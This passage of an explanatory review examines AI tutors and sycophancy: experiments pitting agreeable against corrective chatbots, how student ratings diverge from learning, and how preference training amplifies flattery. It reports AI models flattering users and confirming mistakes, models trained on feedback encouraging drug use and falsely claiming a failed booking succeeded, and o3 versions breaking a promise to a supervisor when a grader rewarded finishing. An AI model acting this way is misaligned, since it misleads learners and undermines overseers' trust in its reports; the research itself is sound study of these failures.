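The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which rewards a program for finding the cases it is looking for without raising false alarms. They calculated each student's improvement as

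improvement = (student's F1 − starting F1) / (fully repaired F1 − starting F1).

Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was not significantly different from zero. The results varied so widely that some students must have made the program worse.

One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem the program didn't have. The chatbot confirmed the mistaken idea and supplied irrelevant code, and the student spent several exchanges trying to get it to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. Correction didn't always work, though. The corrective chatbot told another student, who believed a program wasn't overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to do well on new data), that it was, and the student ignored the advice.

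To measure beliefs, the researchers asked students before and after each task how confident they were that 12 statements about the program were true or false. Students became more confident in the correct answers after using the corrective chatbot, mostly on statements they had initially got wrong. Their confidence did not rise significantly after using the agreeable one. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the effect was on how sure they were. The effect also seemed much smaller among students who used chatbots often, but 24 people are too few to confirm this.

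Students gave the two chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Twelve of the 24 noticed no difference between them, and another five noticed only differences unrelated to agreement, such as formatting. Some who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed the way they had asked their questions. However, students rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas, and felt that their programs had improved more with it.

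The size of the effect probably doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. The corrective chatbot had help from a model that knew the answers, and Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their theories, which gave the agreeable chatbot more mistakes to confirm. They acknowledge that this design may exaggerate the difference. The agreeable chatbot also gave less accurate advice whenever a student was mistaken, so the harm came from false information. A chatbot that said "Great idea!" before a full correction might have done no harm.

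A chatbot can repeat a user's mistakes even without being told to agree. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI. Worse initial rankings led to worse AI advice, and the errors that carried over made people's final decisions worse. Training people to write better prompts reduced this carryover but didn't eliminate it.

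### Praise in students' coursework

None of these experiments used real coursework, but *Emotionally Enriched Feedback via Generative AI* (2024) describes one that did, with a better design for isolating tone. In a first-year engineering course, 425 students wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions, and commented on each other's work. A language model gave them instant feedback on both. One group got neutral comments, and the other got comments from the same prompt with added instructions to include praise, encouragement and emojis. The students were doing their normal work, so they had more reason to care about the comments than participants paid to write to an imaginary shop.

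Even with this design, a model that has to fit praise and emojis into a comment may leave out some criticism, so researchers would also need to count the criticisms in each version. They could avoid the problem by generating the corrections once and adding praise for only half of the students, much as Yang and colleagues added their summary.

In *Evaluation of Few-Shot AI-Generated Feedback on Case Reports in Physical Therapy Education*, students compared two versions of AI feedback on case reports. The version from a prompt without examples contained a lot of praise, and the version from a prompt with examples contained less. One student wanted to read the praise first for motivation, while another called the version with more praise "basically nothing but praise". A student who felt the lack of praise in the other version wondered whether to rebuild the whole report. The versions also differed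 in their advice, so the students weren't reacting to praise alone, and their reactions don't show which version led to better reports.

### Why effort, revision and learning come apart

A student can work harder on a draft without improving it. In both writing experiments, people made more changes in one condition than in another, but their final texts were not detectably better. Effort improves a draft only if the student knows what to change. After a score of 2 out of 10 with no comments, the writer of the uniforms paragraph might add three sentences about how smart uniforms look and never question the claim about Northfield.

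A draft can also improve without the student learning much. If the chatbot says to replace "proves" with "suggests", the student can make the paragraph more accurate in two seconds. Another student might spend an hour looking for a comparison school without finding one. That paragraph would be no better, but the student might remember the problem when writing the next essay.

The table shows each main experiment's results for each outcome. Yang and colleagues' experiment has two rows because they varied two things.

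| Comparison | Learner rating | Effort | Quality of the work | Learning outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain: four personas giving feedback on emails | Not reported for the writing task | More words with the objective persona than with the mildly flattering one | No difference detected | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues: positive summary or none | Fairer with the summary | No difference detected in amount of revision | No difference detected | Not measured |
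| Yang and colleagues: random high or low score | More pleasant with the high score | More revision after the low score | No difference detected | Not measured |
| *Invisible Saboteurs*: agreeable or corrective chatbot | Similar for helpfulness and enjoyment | Students felt more engaged with the corrective chatbot | Much better with the corrective chatbot | More confidence in correct beliefs immediately afterwards, but no later test |

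Learners' ratings of feedback can differ from its effect on their work, even in experiments that don't vary how flattering it is. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Meyer and colleagues in which students revised their texts with or without feedback from GPT-3.5. The feedback had a small effect on the revisions (d = 0.19) but a very large effect on how useful students found it (d = 1.19). In *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, students revised more when identical feedback was labelled as AI-generated, but rated it lower. The MIT Media Lab found the reverse in a study of 148 people learning creative coding. Those given AI-labelled feedback rated it as highly useful but put in less effort than those who believed a human was involved.

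Experimental work by Spiliotopoulou and colleagues, cited in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), suggests that positive AI feedback can also lower effort and intrinsic motivation and make people rely more on AI. This agrees with the effect of the random scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but not with the effect of their positive summary, which didn't change the amount of revision.

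The difference between doing well with AI and learning is clearest when researchers take the AI away. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam without help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, then three more without it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), people in this series of trials did worse after losing the AI than people who had never had it (d of about −0.42), especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

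*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial with a positive result. In this trial of 211 people, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a test taken without it. Most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, but they had chosen to use it that way, so they may have been better learners to begin with.

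These trials varied access to AI, not how flattering its feedback was, so they can't show whether flattery reduces learning. Naveed and Fain's study came close to testing this. Participants got feedback on one email, then wrote the first draft of a second email alone. If flattery had kept people from learning, those drafts should have been worse in the flattering groups. The paper doesn't report this comparison, and its analysis of the final emails adjusts for the quality of each first draft, which would remove any such difference.

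## What students' ratings of feedback measure

Asking students whether they liked feedback is much easier than testing what they learned from it, so the developer of an AI tutor may have thousands of ratings and no test scores. Researchers have not settled whether students rate flattering feedback more highly. In Naveed and Fain's study, people discussing policy gave the objective persona lower ratings, but they hadn't asked for comments on their work. The trainee teachers whom Thomson and colleagues surveyed mostly found ChatGPT's feedback supportive but not valuable, so the answer can depend on which question researchers ask. In Lipnevich and Smith's essay experiment, a short message of praise did not significantly change how helpful students found their feedback.

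### 20,255 drafts and 597 ratings

In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) compared students' ratings with teachers' ratings of the same comments. They added AI feedback to a compulsory online English course for second-year undergraduates. The 1,899 students in the analysis each wrote up to seven short essays and could submit three drafts of each. After submitting a draft, they could open a screen that highlighted their language errors and explained what was wrong and what to do. They could rate each comment with a like or dislike button.

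The students submitted 20,255 drafts, and the software wrote 144,790 comments on them. Students viewed 19,470 of those comments and rated 597. Nearly half of the students (49.76%) never opened the feedback. Only 259 students rated anything, and 188 of them rated a single comment. The other 71, less than 4% of the class, supplied about two-thirds of the ratings.

The paper's breakdown covers 588 ratings, of which 543 (about 92%) were likes and 45 were dislikes. Four experienced English teachers also rated a sample of the comments. Their average score for overall quality was 4.12 out of 5 for comments students liked, 4.04 for those students viewed but didn't rate, and 3.83 for those students disliked. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

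Coyne and colleagues' data don't establish their suggestion that teachers' and students' ratings capture fundamentally different things. Teachers scored the comments students liked slightly higher, though the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and there were very few dislikes to compare. The teachers also agreed with each other only moderately about quality, which would hide part of any real link between their scores and the students' ratings.

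One of the three feedback systems filled in fixed templates, while GPT-4o wrote the comments in the other two. In a balanced sample, only 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with 98% or 99% of GPT-4o's. Teachers gave the template comments an average of 3.1 for quality and GPT-4o's about 4.4. Students liked 90% of the template comments and 94% of GPT-4o's. Both groups rated GPT-4o's comments higher, but a developer who saw only the 90% would have little reason to suspect a problem. Most of the template comments did contain the correction, which may have been all that many students wanted.

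The students who gave ratings mostly liked comments that pointed out grammar errors and how to fix them, so flattery can't explain these likes. They might react differently to hearing that their argument doesn't work.

### What a model could learn from these ratings

A program that predicted a like for every comment would be right about 92% of the time without having learned anything about feedback. Information theory gives a way to measure how little each click adds. If p is the share of likes, the average information in one rating, in bits, is at most

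H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 1 when likes and dislikes are equally common and 0.39 when p is 0.923, so the 588 ratings contain no more information than about 230 evenly split ones.

Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. Suppose students like 92% of comments in one style and 95% in another. A developer would need about 1,080 ratings of each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In this course, students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed, so they would have to view about 36,000 comments in each style, nearly twice as many as the whole class viewed.

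A popular chatbot could collect many ratings, but having more of them wouldn't correct for which students choose to rate. Students who found the feedback useless may have stopped opening it without clicking dislike. A missing rating could mean the student was satisfied, bored or in a hurry. Likes also don't show which of two liked comments is better, even if a teacher would give one a 3 and the other a 5.

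Dislikes can still help developers find and fix faults. Students gave reasons for 22 of their dislikes, and every reason concerned a factual error or a badly placed highlight. However, students can report only the errors they notice.

### Choosing between AI and human comments

Asking students to choose between comments prevents them from liking every one. Liu, Simion and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality*, showed university students three anonymous comments on their own writing. One came from GPT-4, one from Llama 3.1 8B (a much smaller model that can run on a laptop), and one from a teaching assistant or instructor. The table shows which comment students preferred.

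| Course | Students | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory computer science | 176 | 30.1% | 54.5% | 15.3% |
| Operating systems | 80 | 15.0% | 61.3% | 23.8% |
| Writing about AI | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The preference for AI reversed in the writing course, where all seven students who took part chose the human comment. This is unlikely to be chance, since random picks would give that result only about once in 2,187 tries. The cause of the reversal is much less clear. The writing course had 13 students, and its instructor quoted from their reports and gave page numbers. The introductory course had 694 students, and its human markers worked to tight deadlines and mostly wrote short summaries. The students may simply have preferred whichever comment had the most work put into it.

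Students' preference for the small model over GPT-4 also doesn't show that its feedback was more accurate. In the writing course, Llama advised one student to add sources from the early 2010s to a report on generative AI, though almost no relevant research existed then. A student who knew less about the subject might have liked this advice for being so specific.

A much larger survey found that students trusted teachers' feedback more than AI's. Henderson and colleagues surveyed 6,960 students at Australian universities (UTS Education Express, *GenAI vs teachers*, 2025). Half had sought feedback from AI, and those students compared it with their teachers' feedback. *How and why do students use GenAI feedback?* (Glessmer, 2025) reports that more than four in five found both kinds helpful. Nine in ten considered their teachers' feedback trustworthy, but only six in ten said the same of the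 AI's.

A simple like button would miss most of the difference in how helpful students found teachers' and AI feedback, which appears only on a finer scale. Monash University's *Riding the Tiger of AI Feedback*, which gives a somewhat larger total for the survey, reports that 60% of students found teachers' feedback "very helpful", compared with 24% for AI feedback.

Both results can be right, because students in Liu's study compared anonymous comments on the same piece of work, while those in Henderson's recalled feedback whose source they knew, probably on different pieces of work. Henderson's comparison also leaves out students who had never asked AI for feedback, many of whom had avoided it because they doubted its quality.

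### What can raise or lower a rating

Tone is only one influence on ratings, and students don't always agree on what the tone is. In Liu's study, one student called AI feedback "way more friendlier than a human", while others found it "cold and distant".

Clarity and length also affect students' ratings. Many of Liu's students praised the AI comments for their headings, bold text and bullet points. In the introductory course, students rated the human comments the most readable but seldom preferred them, because they also wanted detail. One student explained, "It looked very detailed and had a lot of feedback." Liu and colleagues suspect that beginners take length as a sign of quality, and that more advanced students are better at spotting padding.

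Students in Henderson's survey valued AI because it was available at any time, gave as much feedback as they wanted, and felt less risky to ask than a teacher. These are real benefits, but they have little to do with whether a particular comment is right. For example, a student working the night before a deadline may be grateful for a mediocre reply because it came in time to use.

Students might also rate feedback more highly when it comes with a higher mark. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people found feedback more pleasant when it came with a randomly assigned high score. *Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (Allen, Shanker and Rebello, 2025) found no such pattern in a physics course. GPT-4o, instructed to leave out compliments, marked and commented on students' explanations of how they had solved a quiz question. On the harder quiz, students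 who had answered the question wrongly got an average of 1.1 out of 5 for their explanations, and those who had answered correctly got 2.1. Most students in both groups called the feedback "mostly useful", and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. However, students saw the feedback one to two weeks after the quiz and earned bonus points for completing the survey, so the marks may not have mattered much to them.

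Students probably also rate feedback more highly when it brings immediate success. In the Berkeley programming course, students were more likely to call a comment helpful if they had used it in their next edit. For the Python function that crashes on an empty list, one tutor might write, "Change the last line to `return t / len(x) if x else 0`." Another might ask, "What is `len(x)` when the list is empty?" The first comment gets the tests to pass within seconds. The second takes longer to act on, but the student is more likely to understand the crash. A student who wants to finish the assignment has good reason to give the first comment five stars, even though it contains no flattery.

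Ratings also depend on who students think wrote the feedback. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) found that students generally couldn't tell a language model's feedback from a teacher's, but were likely to resist it once they knew a model had written it. Liu's introductory students mistook GPT-4's comments for human ones 65% of the time, so many who preferred AI feedback may not have realised they were choosing it. An AI label can also have the opposite effect, as in the MIT study of creative coding, where students rated AI-labelled feedback as highly useful.

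Many things influence students' ratings of feedback, so a high rating alone can't show that students enjoyed being flattered. Lipnevich and Smith came close to isolating the effect of praise, but the praise they used was much milder and less personal than a chatbot's can be.

### Feeling taught and learning

Students' ratings can also be wrong because students misjudge how much they have learned. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided the students between two classrooms. In one, small groups tried to solve problems before the instructor explained the solutions. In the other, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened and filled in the same handouts. The classrooms swapped methods for the next topic, so every student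 experienced both.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. They rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class than after the lecture, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. The instructors hadn't seen the tests, and the researcher who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials.

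Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook a smooth explanation for learning. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately.

A news report, *The Dangers of Fluent Lectures*, describes two criticisms of the study. One chemistry instructor wanted a fuller statistical analysis of the negative correlation between feeling and learning, and others considered multiple-choice questions too conventional a test. The first criticism is partly justified. On average, one teaching method produced a stronger feeling of learning but less actual learning than the other, but this doesn't mean that the students who felt they had learned the most had learned the least.

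A similar experiment got a different result. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, 2024) had 146 medical students attend one interactive class and one lecture. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test after the interactive class than after the lecture, and they also rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. They probably struggled less than the physics students, because they had only a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question before hearing the answer and had done teamwork in class before.

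Even here, students' feeling of learning was a poor guide to who had gained. Among students with above-average grades, the interactive class raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 standard deviations but test scores by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Almost all the gain in scores came from students with lower grades.

Students can also come to appreciate harder work. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that overall course evaluations had gone up in every Harvard course his team had converted to active learning. In another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes at the start of the semester explaining why active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of the students said their opinion of its effectiveness had improved.

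These experiments varied how hard students had to work, not how much praise they got. They suggest that a tutor could get high ratings while students learn less, even without flattering them. The corrective reply to the uniforms paragraph includes a question about what else changed at Northfield that year, which the student has to think about. A reply that rewrote the paragraph would be much easier to use, and the student might feel they had been taught better.

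### Do better-rated teachers teach more?

Universities have used student ratings of teaching since the 1920s. The best way to check whether the ratings reflect learning is to study a course whose many sections have different instructors but the same final exam. If students learn more from better-rated instructors, those instructors' sections should score higher on it. Peter Cohen's meta-analysis, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981), covered 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores. Many researchers took this as strong support for the ratings.

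Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies produced most of the correlation between students' ratings of teaching and how much they learn. A correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five sections, but only 0.20 in a study of 100. Publication bias favours significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to report very large correlations. Uttl and colleagues found this pattern in 97 studies, many of which had ten sections or fewer.

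| Studies included | Number | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Those that adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability | 34 | 0.16 | −0.06 |

A correlation of 0.12 means ratings account for only about 1% of the differences in exam results. The −0.06 is not significantly different from zero.

The claim in the paper's subtitle that ratings and learning "are not related" is a little too strong. Before the correction, the confidence interval for the 34 adjusted studies ran from −0.02 to 0.32, which is consistent with a modest link, and the correction itself depends on an estimate of the bias. Instructors of the same course, with the same syllabus and exam, may also differ too little in effectiveness for any rating to distinguish them. Linse (2017) argues that student ratings can be useful information about teaching,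 and that administrators' misuse of them doesn't change that. Uttl and colleagues mainly object to using ratings to decide whom to hire or promote, and accept that instructors can use them as feedback on their own teaching.

The result also depends on when researchers measure learning. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviews studies that followed students into later courses. Students of highly rated teachers did best on the end-of-course test, but students of teachers with relatively low ratings did better in later related courses. Kornell and Hausman speculate that some teachers make a course difficult in ways that lower their ratings but help students remember the material. Students usually rate a chatbot's comment much earlier than they rate a course, often before they have tried to work without the chatbot's help.

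## How training on learners' ratings can produce flattery

Developers can use students' ratings to train the next version of a tutor as well as to judge the current one. If students rate flattering comments even slightly higher than corrective ones, this training can make the tutor much more flattering.

### From ratings to a changed tutor

The method is ordinary preference training, with students as the raters. Once the developer trains the tutor to score well with the reward model, students rate the new tutor's comments, and the process can repeat.

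When students give stars, the reward model can simply predict the number of stars. When they choose between two comments, developers usually assume that each comment has a hidden score, r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

In the Bradley-Terry model, if two comments have equal scores, students choose each half the time. A lead of 0.3 means they choose the higher-scoring comment 57% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. The developer looks for the scores that make the students' actual choices most probable.

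A tutor trained only to maximise the reward could end up writing the same high-scoring comment to everyone. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, and maximise

average reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new tutor's replies. The number β sets how strongly the training resists change.

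At the best balance, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. For that to hold, r − β ln(new probability / old probability) has to be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start their analysis from this result. (They write β for what is 1/β here, so a larger β in their paper means less resistance to change.)

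### An invented example

Suppose a tutor writes only two kinds of comment, flattering and corrective, and at first writes each half the time. Students give the flattering comments 4.4 stars on average and the corrective ones 4.1. The flattering comments raise scores on a later test by 0.10 standard deviations, and the corrective ones raise them by 0.30. These numbers are invented.

Training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.3/0.3), or about 2.7, when β is 0.3, and by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, when β is 0.1.

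| | Before training | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering comments | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| Average rating | 4.25 | 4.32 | 4.39 |
| Average learning gain | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would see a small improvement, even though the learning gain had fallen by almost half. A slight preference for flattery among students is enough to cause this. If the flattering comment's 0.3 lead were in Bradley-Terry scores, only 57% of students would choose it over the corrective one, yet the tutor would end up flattering 95% of the time.

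Training also amplifies errors in the reward model. Suppose students like both kinds of comment equally, but by chance the flattering ones in the data got 0.1 stars more. With β at 0.1, flattery still rises to 73% of the tutor's comments. The error could just as easily have favoured the corrective comments, but either way the tutor would change for no good reason. This is a danger when ratings are as scarce and as uniformly positive as in the English course that Coyne and colleagues studied.

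The result also depends on how often the tutor flattered students before training. If only 1% of its comments were flattering at first, training on the same ratings with a β of 0.1 would raise that to 17%, not 95%. Training can't make a comment more common if the tutor never writes it, however much students would have liked it.

### When praise grows and when learning falls

The example generalises. Let g be anything measurable about a reply, such as how much it praises or how much the student learns from it, and let w be e^(r/β). The new average of g is the old average of g × w divided by the old average of w. Subtracting the old average of g leaves

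change in g = Cov(g, w) / average of w,

with everything on the right calculated over the replies the tutor wrote before training. The covariance, Cov, is positive if replies with more g tend to have a higher w, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. When the training is gentle (β is large), the formula is approximately

change in g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β.

So praise grows if replies with more praise tend to get higher ratings among the tutor's own replies. Learning falls only if replies that teach more tend to get lower ratings. In the example, the covariance of learning and ratings is −0.015. The approximation predicts a fall of 0.05 when β is 0.3, close to the true 0.046. When β is 0.1, it predicts a fall of 0.15, well above the true 0.09.

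Shapira and colleagues prove that the formula holds for any behaviour. They apply it to agreement with false beliefs, but the algebra is the same for learning.

Praise can become more common without any loss of learning. The invented tutor could also write a third kind of comment, which opens with deserved praise and then gives the whole correction. In this example, students rate it 4.6, it teaches as much as the plain corrective comment (0.30), and the tutor starts by writing all three kinds equally often. With β at 0.1, training raises the share of comments containing praise from 67% to 99% and the average learning gain from 0.23 to 0.28. Most of the flattery disappears because students rate the new kind of comment higher.

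Average ratings can also be misleading when training is strong, because e^(r/β) then gives enormous weight to a few very high scores. Suppose corrective comments always get 4.2 stars, while nine in ten flattering comments get 4.0 and one in ten gets 5.0. The flattering comments average only 4.1. With β at 1, their share falls from 50% to 49%. With stronger training, at a β of 0.1, it rises above 99%. A developer who sees no increase in flattery after weak training therefore can't conclude that stronger training is safe.

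Evidence from students' ratings of feedback has not settled whether ratings favour flattery or whether they disfavour learning. The best evidence on the link between ratings and flattery comes from general-purpose assistants.

### What people reward in general assistants

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the early study that made preference data the usual explanation for sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic data set in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from those features.

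Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the workers chose. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also tended to choose more truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023. They wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and compared how the reward model scored different replies. A persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. This is fairly encouraging for a tutor, since a reward model can favour a correction that is good enough.

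Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, giving in to a user's wrong answer and repeating a user's mistake both became less common. But during Claude 2's actual training, repeating mistakes became more common, as did giving kinder feedback when users said they liked or had written the text.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at preference data again but separated appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement, since a student who says their calculation is right may well be right. They used a language model to grade how strongly each reply supported the user, and its grades matched human labels on about 92% of test cases.

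The table shows how much more often people chose the more supportive of two replies than the less supportive one, in percentage points. Sharma and colleagues used the same Anthropic data. On Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies to their own messages, and Community Alignment has annotators from five countries.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
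| Valid claim about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable claim about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The people choosing often favoured support where the user deserved it, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it in both rows where support was more doubtful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. They also point out that a model could wrongly learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where agreement was right.

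Even small gaps can matter, because training can amplify them. In the Anthropic data, the chosen reply was the more supportive one about 59% of the time, excluding ties. If support alone explained that split, the more supportive reply would lead by about 0.35 in Bradley-Terry score, slightly more than the lead that produced 95% flattery in the invented example. But support surely isn't the only difference between the replies, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any model on these data, so the calculation shows only that a small preference could have a large effect.

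Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification more directly. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

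The change had the same sign as the gap, as the formula predicts. This also means that reward models scored correction higher on most of the questions. But these questions had known answers, and a reward model may be less reliable at judging the quality of an argument in an essay.

### Training on users' own reactions

Preference data usually comes from paid raters, but companies have also trained assistants on ordinary users' reactions. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

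The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

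Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it mainly because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The release process included no test for sycophancy. The users' approval should have counted for less, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win that sort of approval.

This is good evidence that rating-based training can go wrong in a real product, but it can't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

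Meta ran a cleaner test, which Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's chatbot could put a heart on a reply. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million messages for each version.

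| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on experts' choices. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks but didn't get longer. The chatbot also said goodbye more often, sometimes in every reply, because users tended to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

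Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the version trained without them. This isn't flattery, but it may be the most worrying change for a tutor. Most of the questions Han and colleagues counted were offers of further help, but if a tutor lost the habit of asking questions, the student who wrote "proves" might never be asked "What else changed there that year?"

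Users put a heart on about 0.1% of replies, so even the 28% increase raised the rate to only about 0.128%. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, not in schoolwork. The experiment measured positive tone rather than unearned praise.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. The model learned to encourage drug use and to say that a failed booking had gone through when the simulated users rewarded those responses. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to recognise them from the description of their personality and behaved normally with the others.

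Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results don't show how often real people would reward them. They do show that an average can hide the problem. A tutor that flattered only the few students who rewarded flattery would look honest in most conversations. Standard tests of sycophancy also often failed to identify the manipulative models.

### Learning to please the grader

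A tutor trained on ratings might learn a habit, such as opening with a compliment, or learn to work out what the rater wants and supply it. The two would be hard to tell apart as long as every rater liked compliments. If a teacher who disliked praise began to check the comments, the tutor with the habit would keep praising, while the other might become strict for as long as it expected the teacher to judge.

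*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this second tendency. The paper calls it reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, defines the measure as

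grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it,

with the leadership, or the user, always on the opposite side from the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish a programming task without it.

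| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow in tests of harmless choices, such as which of two programming styles to use. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any articles as after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so most of its gap comes from the articles about honesty.

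These results concern automatic graders in programming and similar tasks, not students' star ratings, and the saved versions were unfinished. They make it plausible that long training on any score can teach a model to favour the score's source, but whether learner ratings do this is unknown. The same method could help test it. When Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained copies of another model to favour the user, the grader or the company's leadership, the measure correctly identified the favoured party on a set of short Python tasks.

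### Has it happened to a tutor?

No one has documented a deployed tutor becoming more flattering because its developer trained it on learners' ratings. GPT-4o is the closest case, since many students use ChatGPT for feedback, but OpenAI did not report how the update affected comments on student work.

Research on tutors has mostly used training signals other than learners' ratings. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models, only 15 of which trained or otherwise optimised the tutor for teaching. The signals it describes include scores for teaching quality, predictions of whether the student will answer the next question correctly, and the behaviour of simulated students. It describes no tutor trained on students' likes or star ratings. But companies don't have to publish how they train their products, so it is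 quite possible that one has trained a tutor this way without documenting it.

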